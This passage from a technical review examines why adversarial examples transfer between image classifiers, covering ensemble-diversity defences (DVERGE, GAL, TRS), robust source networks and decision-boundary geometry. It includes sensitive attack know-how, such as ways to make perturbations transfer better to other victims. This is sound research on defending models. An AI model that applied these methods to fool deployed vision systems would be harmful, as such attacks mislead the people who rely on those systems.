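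Yang and colleagues then attacked each network in a group of three with 50 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. Only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one network also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% with ADP, an earlier method that makes the networks spread probability differently over the wrong labels. With GAL, which makes the networks' input gradients less similar, more than 80% of examples transferred between two of the three networks. As a rough comparison for ordinary training, Nakkiran's PGD examples made a separately trained ResNet-18 give the attacker's chosen label 52% of the time at the same budget.

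The table shows the percentage of pictures that each group of three networks classified correctly by averaging their outputs. For the attack from outside, Yang and colleagues used separate, ordinarily trained groups to make 30 altered versions of each picture, and counted the picture as correct only if the tested group classified all 30 correctly.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Attack from outside, 0.03 | Direct attack, 0.01 | Direct attack, 0.03 |
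|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| ADP | 92.8 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 39.8 | 9.3 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 48.2 |

The DVERGE networks were harder to fool directly than ordinary ones, which explains some of the fall in transfer. It can't explain all of it. At a perturbation size of 0.03, a direct attack fooled the group on nearly every picture, while examples made on one member seldom fooled another. The networks were still vulnerable, but mostly to changes in different directions.

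The direct attack also shows that one perturbation can affect several networks even when transfer between them is low. If one of the three networks puts all its probability on a wrong label and the other two still put nearly all of theirs on the right one, the group's average favours the right label. The attack must therefore have changed the outputs of more than one network, probably by combining patterns that work against different members.

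DVERGE didn't always make the networks fail differently. In a group of five networks trained with larger changes allowed in the altered pictures, 79% of the examples made on one network fooled another, and 48% of those made on the second fooled the first. Yang and colleagues didn't explain this exception.

The protection was also weaker when the attack came from separately trained DVERGE groups. A group of three then classified 23.8% of pictures correctly at 0.03, compared with 51.0% when the attack came from ordinary groups. Perhaps separate DVERGE groups use many of the same patterns. Or DVERGE may produce better source networks, since it makes networks slightly robust.

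### Making one network's features hard to predict from another's

In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) first tried to make two networks different by pushing their weights apart. They trained two small convolutional networks together on MNIST, with an extra loss that rewarded a chosen distance between the weights. The distance did not affect how well FGSM examples transferred.

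The two networks still responded to pictures in nearly the same way. A linear formula could predict the second network's late-layer responses from the first's almost perfectly, for both ordinary and adversarial pictures. Networks with very different weights can therefore represent the same information.

Wiedeman and Wang then trained the networks to make this prediction fail. For each batch, they fitted the best linear prediction of Z₂ from Z₁ and measured its quality as

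R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (total squared size of Z₂)

The two networks then learned together to lower

L(f₁, x, y) + L(f₂, x, y) + λ · C

where λ was 0.05 and C is the correlation loss:

C = log(total squared size of Z₂) − log(squared prediction error)

C equals −log(1 − R²) if we leave out a small constant that keeps the logarithms stable. C is 4.6 if the prediction captures 99% of Z₂, 0.9 if it captures 60%, and 0 if it captures nothing. Training therefore rewards the second network for features that a linear formula can't recover from the first.

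The paper gives the transfer rates before and after only in a graph. They fell substantially at all three perturbation budgets tested (0.05, 0.10 and 0.15), while average accuracy on ordinary digits dropped from 97% to about 95%. Larger perturbations still transferred more often than smaller ones. The budgets were large, about 13 to 38 brightness levels, but MNIST digits are simple, high-contrast pictures.

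Wiedeman and Wang also tested two networks that shared most of their weights. They built an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, that split into two paths only at its narrowest part. They attacked one path so that a classifier would mislabel its reconstruction, then tested the classifier on the other path's reconstruction. Without the correlation loss, the classifier almost always got both reconstructions right or both wrong. With the loss, it often got only one right, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

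Wiedeman and Wang suggest two possible explanations for the reduction. Removing the linear relationship might be enough, in which case both networks could keep the same information in different forms. Or the loss might make the networks use less of the same information, which would probably reduce accuracy somewhat. Accuracy did fall a great deal when λ was above 0.1.

These methods may not work equally well on every kind of data. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) tested groups of heart-signal classifiers under strong attacks. On one dataset, a version of the correlation loss that takes less computation made the groups more accurate, while DVERGE did about as well as ordinary training.

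Two networks with the same architecture and training pictures can therefore have largely different weaknesses. Ordinary training usually gives them similar ones, but neither the data nor the architecture makes this inevitable. CIFAR-10 seems to contain several sets of fragile patterns that are good enough for accurate classification, since the DVERGE group lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the new weaknesses may be quirks like those Nakkiran found, which have nothing to do with useful patterns.

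### Slightly robust networks make better sources

Training can also increase transfer. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared ResNet-50 source networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. The training budgets were as small as 0.1 in the Euclidean norm. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a change of 0.1 would alter each colour value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

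They took 1,000 pictures, gave each a random target label, and attacked each source for 300 steps at 16/255. The table shows how often some of the victims gave the target label when the attack raised the target's logit. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Victim | Source with ordinary training | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
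| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The victim networks were the same in all three columns, so their general fragility can't explain the differences, which must come from the source network. Examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never made ViT give the target label, but giving the ResNet a tiny amount of adversarial training raised the rate more than eightfold without changing its architecture.

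Sources adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 worked best against the convolutional victims. Springer and colleagues suggest that networks with stronger adversarial training don't use many of the fragile patterns that ordinary victims use, so attacks built on those networks don't alter the patterns. More robust sources worked better against victims that had also had strong adversarial training. Examples from an ordinary source hardly transferred to those victims.

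Another possible explanation is that perturbations made on robust sources contain more real features of the target object. This seems more likely for the source trained at 1, and could help explain why CLIP failed most often on its examples. It is less convincing for the source trained at 0.1, which had learned to resist only very small changes.

### Smoothness against similarity

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the best training budget as a compromise between the source network's smoothness, meaning that its input gradient changes little from one point to the next, and how closely its gradients match the victim's.

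Adversarial training makes a network smoother because it penalises any sharp rise in the loss near a training picture. If the loss is already at a local minimum for that picture, the largest rise within a Euclidean distance of ε is approximately

½ · σ · ε²

where σ is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. Training at a larger ε therefore puts more pressure on the network to lower σ. On a smooth network, an attack's steps are less likely to follow small bumps in the loss that no other network has.

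But adversarial training also makes the source's gradients less similar to those of ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the altered training pictures no longer follow the distribution of natural ones. In their measurements, small training budgets made networks much smoother and lowered gradient similarity only a little. At larger budgets, the networks were already smooth, but similarity kept falling. This pattern matches the rise and fall in transfer, although the researchers present the explanation as a conjecture.

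They tested the idea by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 in many ways and attacking them with PGD. The victim networks all had ordinary training. The table shows some of the results at 8/255, in per cent. Mixup blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, and label smoothing trains a network to be slightly less than certain. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights that keep the loss low even when the weights change a little.

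| Training of the source | VGG-16: any wrong label | DenseNet-121: any wrong label | VGG-16: target label | DenseNet-121: target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 93.0 | 32.7 | 68.8 |
| Mixup, weak | 49.1 | 74.0 | 13.8 | 33.3 |
| CutMix, weak | 37.6 | 62.8 | 8.3 | 20.8 |
| CutMix, strong | 15.7 | 22.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Label smoothing, weak | 44.8 | 61.8 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial, small budget | 82.7 | 92.2 | 52.4 | 72.6 |
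| SAM | 94.1 | 99.6 | 65.7 | 94.0 |
| SAM with a penalty on input sensitivity | 96.6 | 99.9 | 77.6 | 97.6 |

Adversarial examples from source networks with the same architecture and original training images fooled VGG-16 between 15.7% and 96.6% of the time, depending on how the source was trained. CutMix and Mixup alter the images during training, but SAM, which does not, also had a large effect.

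Adversarial training didn't always help. At 4/255, it lowered the rate against DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3%. Smoothness alone doesn't predict the best source. A penalty on input sensitivity made networks smoother than SAM did, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, examples from SAM-trained networks fooled each of the four victims more often. Zhang and colleagues found that combining the penalty with SAM worked best in most tests, as their account would predict.

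Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples made on vision transformers may transfer poorly partly because of how these models are usually trained, which often includes Mixup or CutMix. Some of the low transfer from transformers to convolutional networks could therefore come from training methods that make any network a poor source, rather than from the transformers' architecture.

### Hardened networks attacking each other

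In their December 2025 study, Awad and colleagues built a collection of 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Their main transfer test used only part of the collection. The sources were small versions of DenseNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet and ViT, and the victims were eight larger networks, including ViT-Base. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet pictures at 16/255 with a method called MIG, which adds up the gradients along a path from a black picture to the real one. This is meant to identify the pixels that matter most.

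The table gives the victims' average accuracy on the altered pictures, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Source | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Each column compares attacks on the same victims, so differences within a column show the effect of changing the source. Adversarially trained sources produced more effective attacks on both kinds of victim, but the improvement was much larger against adversarially trained victims. When source and victim were both adversarially trained, the victim's accuracy fell to 9.0% if both were convolutional networks and 12.0% if both were transformers. Adversarially trained sources were also more effective when one network was convolutional and the other was a transformer.

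Comparing the two columns is less reliable. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, so some of the hardened victims' errors may be unrelated to the attack. This could exaggerate how well attacks transfer between hardened networks, but it can't explain why the same hardened victims did so much worse against hardened sources than against ordinary ones.

The source networks being compared also differed in more than adversarial training. Awad and colleagues trained the hardened networks themselves with one method but took the ordinary ones from a public library, so the ordinary ones may have been trained with different augmentation or other settings. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much such settings can matter.

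### Do robust networks become alike?

Adversarial examples made on one hardened network might often fool another because adversarial training leads both to use the same features. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust networks trained for the same task become very similar, whatever their architecture or starting weights. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this claim on three datasets.

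They used ordinary photographs and pictures rebuilt with Ilyas and colleagues' method, which keeps the features one network uses but not necessarily any others. If a second network responds to the rebuilt pictures as the first does, the two probably use similar features.

Networks responded more similarly to the rebuilt pictures as their robustness increased, on all three datasets. This fits the strong transfer between hardened networks, although Klabunde and colleagues didn't test adversarial examples. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a related result for ResNets and VGGs trained on CIFAR-10. When both networks had adversarial training, picture changes that left one network's internal response unchanged tended to have little effect on the other's, even when the architectures differed. This overlap was smaller when only one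 network had adversarial training.

The results were different for ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar internal responses, but this trend mostly disappeared on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. More robust networks also gave matching labels less often, and their lower accuracy alone didn't explain this.

Much of the disagreement came from the final layer, which turns features into labels. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that layer in the robust ImageNet networks and trained the new one on ordinary pictures, most pairs agreed more often than even ordinary networks did. Networks can therefore have similar features but use them differently to choose a label. This may be one reason an attack can succeed on two networks but produce different wrong answers.

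Training also affects which natural photographs networks get wrong. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that two networks' errors are less correlated the more their training methods differ. Their features overlap, but each network has some that the other lacks. Combining their features improved classification more when the networks had learned from different datasets than when only their starting weights differed. The best combination was a ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP.

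Meding and colleagues found about the same agreement between networks after changing the optimiser, batch size or learning rate, but those are small changes compared with a new dataset or training goal. Adversarial training can make networks agree less on ordinary photographs even though their adversarial examples transfer better.

### Alignment after one training step

Some alignment between different networks' adversarial perturbations appears almost as soon as training begins. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of fully connected networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The two networks in each pair started with different random weights and saw different images in their first training steps. After each step, BenShmuel measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations, averaged over 100 test images.

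Before training, the angle was close to 90°, as it would be between random directions. After one training step on 128 pictures, it was below 40°. Both networks were still 50% accurate, the same as guessing, and didn't begin to improve until steps 3 and 10. A convolutional network and VGG-11 showed the same effect. However, 50% accuracy doesn't prove that the networks had learned nothing useful, because a network that calls every picture a cat is 50% accurate even if its scores have begun to separate the classes slightly.

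A little algebra shows how this can happen. In one step of ordinary gradient descent, the weights w leading into a unit in the first layer change by

−η · (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_B x_B)

where x₁ to x_B are the pictures in the batch, η is the learning rate and each c is a number that depends on the unit and the picture. The change is therefore a weighted sum of photographs. Since photographs have a lot in common, such sums can point in similar directions even when the batches contain different pictures. BenShmuel found average angles of about 74° to 76° between these changes in two networks, compared with about 89° for random directions.

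The input gradient is a weighted sum of the first layer's weights. Once training has changed these weights by a large amount compared with their random starting values, the two networks' input gradients also become aligned. The optimiser affects how soon this happens. Ordinary gradient descent makes only small changes when the weight gradients are small, whereas Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by about the full learning rate. As this would suggest, BenShmuel found a stronger effect with Adam.

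Early alignment could lead two networks towards similar solutions, but it isn't the same as attacks transferring between them. BenShmuel ignored the sign of the alignment, so directions 140° apart counted as 40° apart. Some of the pairs counted as aligned may therefore resemble classifiers A and E in the four-pixel example, where an attack on A made E's correct answer more secure.

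## Do similar decision boundaries explain the sharing?

To test whether similar decision boundaries explain transfer, researchers must measure the similarity separately from the transfer rate. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues made the first such measurements in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), mainly on handwritten digits from MNIST.

### How many directions fool a network?

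A network has only one input gradient for each picture, but many other directions also raise the loss. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many of these directions are at right angles to one another. The more of them two networks have, the more likely the networks are to share some.

Suppose a perturbation of Euclidean length ε must raise the loss by γ to fool the network, whose gradient is g. Under the linear approximation, a step of length ε along a unit direction r raises the loss by ε(g·r), so r works if g·r is at least γ/ε. For k perpendicular unit directions, Pythagoras's theorem gives

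(g·r₁)² + … + (g·rₖ)² ≤ ‖g‖²

If every term on the left is at least (γ/ε)², it follows that

k ≤ (ε‖g‖ / γ)²

The quantity ε‖g‖ is the rise in loss from a full step along the gradient. If that step raises the loss ten times as much as necessary, there is room for 100 perpendicular directions that each raise it enough. Directions that all make the same angle with the gradient reach this limit, as long as k doesn't exceed the number of input values. (The paper prints the ratio upside down. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a follow-up also led by Tramèr, gives the correct form.)

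For example, take a picture with four pixels and the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 2. With a budget of 1, a full gradient step raises the loss by 2. If a rise of 1 is enough to fool the network, the formula allows (2/1)² = 4 directions. Each one can be a change to a single pixel, since raising any pixel by 1 raises the loss by 1.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of MNIST networks, one fully connected and one convolutional. The fully connected networks differed in depth, and the convolutional networks differed in features including the size and number of their filters. The table gives averages for perturbations of length 5.

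| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fooled the source | 44.3 | 15.2 |
| Directions that also fooled the victim | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fooled the victim | 89% | 63% |

The adversarial examples around a digit fill a continuous region with many dimensions, and two networks can share much of it. Only 15% of directions transferred between the convolutional networks, compared with 56% for the other pair. Convolutional networks are closer to the ones people use on photographs, so the often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions is probably a poor guide to how much those networks share.

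Tramèr and colleagues call the region a subspace, but *Ensemble Adversarial Training* notes that "cone" is more accurate. A subspace would include the zero perturbation and the reverse of every perturbation, which lowers the loss under the linear approximation.

A perturbation of length 5 is large for a digit image. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, it changes each one by about 46 brightness levels. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the decision boundary was only about 4 away along the straight line towards the nearest digit of another class. Some perturbations of length 5 could therefore contain visible parts of other digits.

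### How far apart are two boundaries?

To compare boundaries, Tramèr and colleagues started at a picture x and moved in a straight line along a unit direction d. The distance to a classifier's boundary is

D(f) = the smallest ε > 0 at which f(x + εd) differs from f(x)

and the gap between the boundaries of two classifiers is

|D(f₁) − D(f₂)|

They measured both in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test picture of another class, and towards a random input that the classifier assigns to another class. The classifiers were a neural network, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

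When a neural network was the source, its boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the gap between it and a second network's boundary was 0.32. A step of about 1.96 would therefore usually cross both. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, but a step of about 2.27 would still usually be enough. The attack took a step of 5, so it was likely to cross both boundaries in either case.

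These are averages, so some pictures will have much larger gaps. The argument also assumes that a network keeps giving wrong answers once a picture has crossed its boundary. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found exceptions on ImageNet, where moving a picture further in a single direction could switch the networks' answers between wrong and correct several times.

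Another test by Tramèr and colleagues fits the idea that overshooting matters. They searched for perturbations only inside the small region around each digit where the network is exactly linear. This method can find smaller perturbations than a gradient step, but only 17% of them transferred, compared with about 95% for gradient steps of length 5.

In the adversarial direction, though, a small gap is nearly the same as transfer. The gaps in the other two directions are better evidence, because nobody chose those directions to fool a network. For most pairs of classifiers, these gaps were also smaller than the distance from the picture to the boundary. Towards the nearest digit of another class, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 from the picture, and the other classifiers' boundaries were less than 1 from logistic regression's. Some of this closeness follows from accuracy, since two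 classifiers that label both digits correctly must each change their answer somewhere between the two digits. When the support vector machine was the source, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger, probably because it learned a separate classifier for each digit.

The small shift after adversarial training suggests that the training hid the network's gradient more than it moved the boundary. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found the same problem on ImageNet with an Inception-v3 trained on one-step attacks. With perturbations of about 16/255, a direct one-step attack made the network fail on 26.6% of pictures, while the best attack transferred from another network made it fail on 40.8%. But Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that stronger adversarial training moved boundaries further from the pictures and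 made them flatter.

### A perturbation from the data alone

If boundaries are close because the classifiers learned from the same data, it should be possible to fool them without attacking any of them. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST's 3s and 7s. They took half the difference between the average pictures of the two classes,

δ = ½ (average of class +1 − average of class −1)

and moved every picture a distance ε towards the other class:

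r = −ε · y · δ / ‖δ‖

where y is the picture's label, +1 or −1. No network plays any part in computing r.

If the means of two classes differ by 2δ, their average scores under a linear classifier with weights w differ by 2(w·δ). An accurate classifier normally scores one class much higher than the other, so w·δ must be positive, and moving against δ lowers the score of the higher-scoring class. A step of length ‖δ‖ toward the other class takes the average member of a class to the midpoint between the two class means, which is roughly where the classifier is undecided.

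A neural network's last layer is also a linear classifier, but it works on the features φ(x) from the layers below. The perturbation fools it only if moving the picture along δ also moves the features towards the other class. Tramèr and colleagues split the change in the features into two perpendicular parts:

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α · δᵩ + β · δᵩ⊥

Here δᵩ is half the difference between the classes' average features, and δᵩ⊥ is a perpendicular vector of the same length. If Δ is the cosine between the last layer's weights and δᵩ, their proof guarantees that some pictures fool the network when

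average of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ) / Δ) · average of |β|

provided that Δ is also much larger than the network's error rate. The 1 is the step to the midpoint, and the last term allows for sideways movement that might cancel it. The table shows the results for ε = 4.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Δ | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
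| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

Every linear or quadratic classifier that Tramèr and colleagues found with a Δ of zero or less had low accuracy. An accurate linear classifier and an accurate quadratic classifier for this task must therefore share a weakness, in a direction that depends only on the data. Kumano and colleagues' weighted sum of training images points in the same direction if the weights are equal and the classes are the same size.

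The convolutional network was the most accurate and the hardest to fool, so its features seem to preserve this direction less well. The same happened with all ten digits and a budget of 0.3 in the maximum norm, where accuracy ranged from 2% for the linear classifier to 66% for the convolutional network. Some altered digits showed a faint trace of the other digit, although people could still easily read the original, so the classifiers may have been responding partly to a real but weak picture of a 7.

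### Vulnerable to different perturbations

Two classifiers can learn the same task well, both be easy to fool, and still not share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a modified set of 3s and 7s. On the ordinary digits, gradient attacks of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time. They then changed two pixels near the centre of each picture so that the two had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

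The product of the two central pixels predicts the class perfectly, but neither pixel alone gives any information about it. A quadratic classifier can use the product, while a linear classifier can only add up weighted pixels and has to rely on the rest of the digit. After both were trained on the altered digits, an ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear classifier, and changing the signs of the central pixels so that their product reversed fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack worked on the other classifier, so an attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

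The classifiers had the same training pictures and labels, so common data don't guarantee common weaknesses. Shared weaknesses depend on which patterns in the data each architecture can use, as in Ortega Caro and colleagues' experiment with faint added signals. But nearly all image networks can learn a product of two pixels, and their boundaries can differ even when such a pattern is available to all of them. Yang and colleagues' DVERGE networks had the same design and data, and training alone made their weaknesses differ.

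### Why one pattern can fool a network on most pictures

Universal perturbations raise the similar question of why a single network's boundary would have the same weak directions near unrelated pictures. The smallest perturbation that changes a picture's label meets the boundary at a right angle, so it points along the boundary's normal there. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) worked out what follows if the normals near most pictures lie in a space of only m dimensions.

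Suppose every picture is 1 unit from a flat boundary. A random unit vector from the m-dimensional space typically has a cosine of about 1/√m with any given normal, so a step of about √m along it, forwards or backwards, will often reach the boundary. Random noise isn't confined to this space, so it needs a step of about √d, where d is the number of input values. If m is 100 and d is 150,528, the step is about 10 within the space and 388 for random noise. The proof requires a longer step, about 82, to guarantee that at least 80% of the labels change in one direction or the other, but this is still far less than 388.

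Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the idea on CaffeNet, using ImageNet pictures, in their earlier paper on universal perturbations. They collected the normals to the decision boundary near many pictures and found the 100 directions that captured most of them. A random vector from this space fooled the network on 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for random noise of the same length, which was about 5 brightness levels per colour value. Their full algorithm reached about 85%, so shared normals account for only part of the effect.

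The 2017 analysis attributes much of the rest to curvature. When the boundary bends towards the picture, which the researchers call positive curvature, a sideways step can cross it, whereas a sideways step of any length would miss a flat boundary. Suppose the picture is 1 unit from the nearest point on the boundary, and the region with the correct label lies inside a circle of radius 5 that touches the boundary at that point. The circle's centre is then 4 units behind the picture, so a sideways step of 3 units reaches the circle, because 3² + 4² = 5².

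To look for such bends, the researchers measured the curvature of the decision boundary of LeNet, a small convolutional network, near 100 CIFAR-10 training pictures. They averaged the results and kept the few directions with the strongest positive curvature. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new pictures, and were a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. Mixtures of the normals fooled it much less often.

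Some of the same curved directions occur in other networks. LeNet's space of curved directions overlapped only partly with that of Network in Network, another CIFAR-10 network, but far more than two random spaces would. On ImageNet, the researchers found a direction using CaffeNet and drew cross-sections of VGG-16's boundary along it. Most of the sections they show bend towards the picture. This shared curvature could explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks, but a few cross-sections aren't enough to tell how much of the transfer it accounts for.

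However, Paiton and colleagues measured an ordinary ResNet's boundary at points near 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that, on average, it curved away from the picture. At every point it curved towards the picture in some directions and away in others, so it could still curve strongly towards the picture in a few. But it also curved away on average within the directions where it was closest to each picture. Those directions were specific to each picture, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged over many pictures to find shared ones. Both results may be right, but they don't show that boundaries generally curve towards the pictures.

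### Gradient alignment, gradient size and smoothness

Researchers can use gradients to describe the loss near an image without locating the decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues tested their formula, which combines gradient size and alignment, on MNIST's 8s and 9s. They used several kinds of classifier, each with strong and weak regularisation, and trained the source and victim models on separate sets of 5,900 digits.

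Pairs of classifiers with better-aligned gradients had more similar perturbations, and attacks transferred between them came closer to the effect of a direct attack. Among classifiers of the same kind, strongly regularised ones were harder to fool because their gradients were smaller, but attacks made on them also transferred better. Demontis and colleagues explain the better transfer by the loss of these classifiers changing less when they are trained on a different sample of the same data. If the loss changes a lot, an attack may reach a maximum that exists only in the classifier it was made on.

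Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no useful gradient, but adversarial examples made on other classifiers still fooled them. One tree classified an image as an "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002. An attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the classification. A classifier can therefore have a boundary very close to an image even where gradient alignment is undefined.

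Comparing gradients at the image can also be misleading when the boundaries aren't smooth. For example, two zigzag boundaries could follow the same straight line, with one sloping up at 45 degrees wherever the other slopes down. Their normals would be perpendicular almost everywhere, but if the zigzags were tiny, any step that clearly crossed one boundary would also cross the other.

*TRS* (2021), named after a training method called Transferability Reduced Smooth, turns this into limits on the transfer rate. For two networks F and G and a targeted attack that always fools F, the probability of transfer is at most

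(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on ordinary pictures, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network gives for the target label, and ε is the budget in the Euclidean norm. B is the greatest length of either gradient, and S is the largest cosine between the two gradients. The gradient of either network can change by at most β for each unit of distance, so a small β means a smooth network.

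If two gradients have a cosine of S, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of √((1 + S)/2) with each. For perpendicular gradients, that is 0.71, so one perturbation can have 71% of the greatest possible effect on each network. This helps explain why attacks on several sources at once can work even when the sources' gradients are nearly perpendicular.

Suppose each network has an average loss of 0.05, ℓ_min is 5, ε is 0.5, B is 4 and β is 1. The limit is 13% if the gradients can be identical (S = 1) and 7.5% if they are always perpendicular (S = 0). If the networks are less smooth, with a β of 5, the limit for perpendicular gradients rises to 30%. If β is large enough, the denominator becomes negative and the formula gives no limit. Perpendicular gradients therefore guarantee low transfer only when the networks are also smooth. Because B, S and β are extremes over all inputs, the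 formula is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting the transfer rate between two real networks.

*TRS* also tests groups of networks that classify pictures together. When training made the networks' gradients perpendicular without also making the networks smooth over a region around each picture, a 50-step PGD attack reduced the group's accuracy to 0% on both MNIST (at a budget of 0.1) and CIFAR-10 (at 0.01). With smoothness added, accuracy was 93.0% on MNIST and 50.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.2% and 37.1% for DVERGE.

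The difference is large, but these attacks targeted the whole group directly. Smoothness makes each individual network harder to fool, so the accuracy figures don't show how much of the gain came from reduced sharing. The result is consistent with GAL's poor performance in Yang and colleagues' comparison. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) introduced GAL to shrink the shared space of adversarial directions by making gradients less aligned, but according to *TRS*, reducing alignment isn't enough.

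### From digits to photographs

Networks trained on MNIST are likely to have similar decision boundaries. The digits are centred and nearly black and white, and a linear classifier can tell 3s from 7s with 98% accuracy, so almost any method will find much the same large differences between the classes. Photographs contain far more patterns that could identify a class, so two networks could rely on different ones. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation based on linear behaviour also came from small datasets.

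*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples* argues that similar gradients don't explain the sharing on ImageNet. The gradients of its five networks were nearly perpendicular to one another, although the networks' decision boundaries aligned well. With so many dimensions, nearly perpendicular gradients can still be much better aligned than random directions. But the finding suggests that the networks share much that the gradient at the original picture doesn't capture.

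*Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) found that gradients from different ImageNet networks were more alike at points on the decision boundary than at the original pictures. An attack that averages the gradients of several boundary points transferred better than earlier methods, by 10.8 percentage points from convolutional networks to transformers and 13.6 from transformers to convolutional networks. This is useful evidence for similar boundaries because the researchers compared the gradients first and then used the result to improve the attack.

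The large adversarial regions found on MNIST also exist on ImageNet. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* extended the counting method to the maximum norm and applied it to 500 pictures. For an ordinary Inception-v3, it found more than 50 perpendicular adversarial directions for 30% of the pictures. For the version trained on one-step attacks, it found none for about 80% of pictures and at least 90 for most of the others, probably because the gradient was so often misleading. It tested each network separately, so the results don't show how many directions two ImageNet networks share. That number could be small even when each network has many, as with Tramèr and colleagues' convolutional pair.

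Paiton and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10 without using a linear approximation. They searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions. These findings count against the idea that adversarial examples are rare, isolated pockets, which two networks would be unlikely to share.

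### A rival explanation or a description?

Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that transfer depends only on decision boundaries. They prove that an adversarial example transfers exactly when a boundary of each network separates it from the original image. This is true of any two classifiers, so it does not explain why the networks' boundaries should be close to each other.

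The statement helps answer two objections to the idea that networks have similar boundaries. The first is that transfer is often asymmetric, while similarity is symmetric. But similar boundaries can still be at different distances from a picture. Suppose that along some direction, network A's boundary is 1 unit away and network B's is 2. An attack that stops just past A's boundary fools only A, while one that stops just past B's fools both. The second objection is that similar boundaries should lead to the same wrong label, yet targeted attacks transfer less often than untargeted ones. But two networks can agree on where "cat" ends and still assign different labels beyond that boundary.

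Katzir and Elovici trace decision boundaries to the training data, the learning algorithm and the random starting weights. I think they are right, and that geometry describes the step between those causes and the shared failures, so it doesn't compete with them as an explanation. The class-mean perturbation shows that the data determine a common weak direction, and the altered digits show that the form of the classifier determines which pattern it uses. *TRS* tries to change the geometry by adding terms to the training loss. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of boundaries much more than architecture did, although their main comparison covered only two ResNets.

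Katzir and Elovici's experiment shows how similar decision boundaries can be when networks differ only in their starting weights. They trained 101 convolutional networks with the same design on the same MNIST data, using one as the source and the other 100 as victims. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digits, all very close to the source's boundary, and recorded the share of victims each example fooled. This share had a standard deviation of only 0.02 among examples made from the same digit, compared with 0.18 across all the examples. Whether an example transferred therefore depended far more on the original digit than on the particular perturbation, perhaps because some digits lie close to the boundary in nearly every network.

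## How could training data shape the same weak points inside separate networks?

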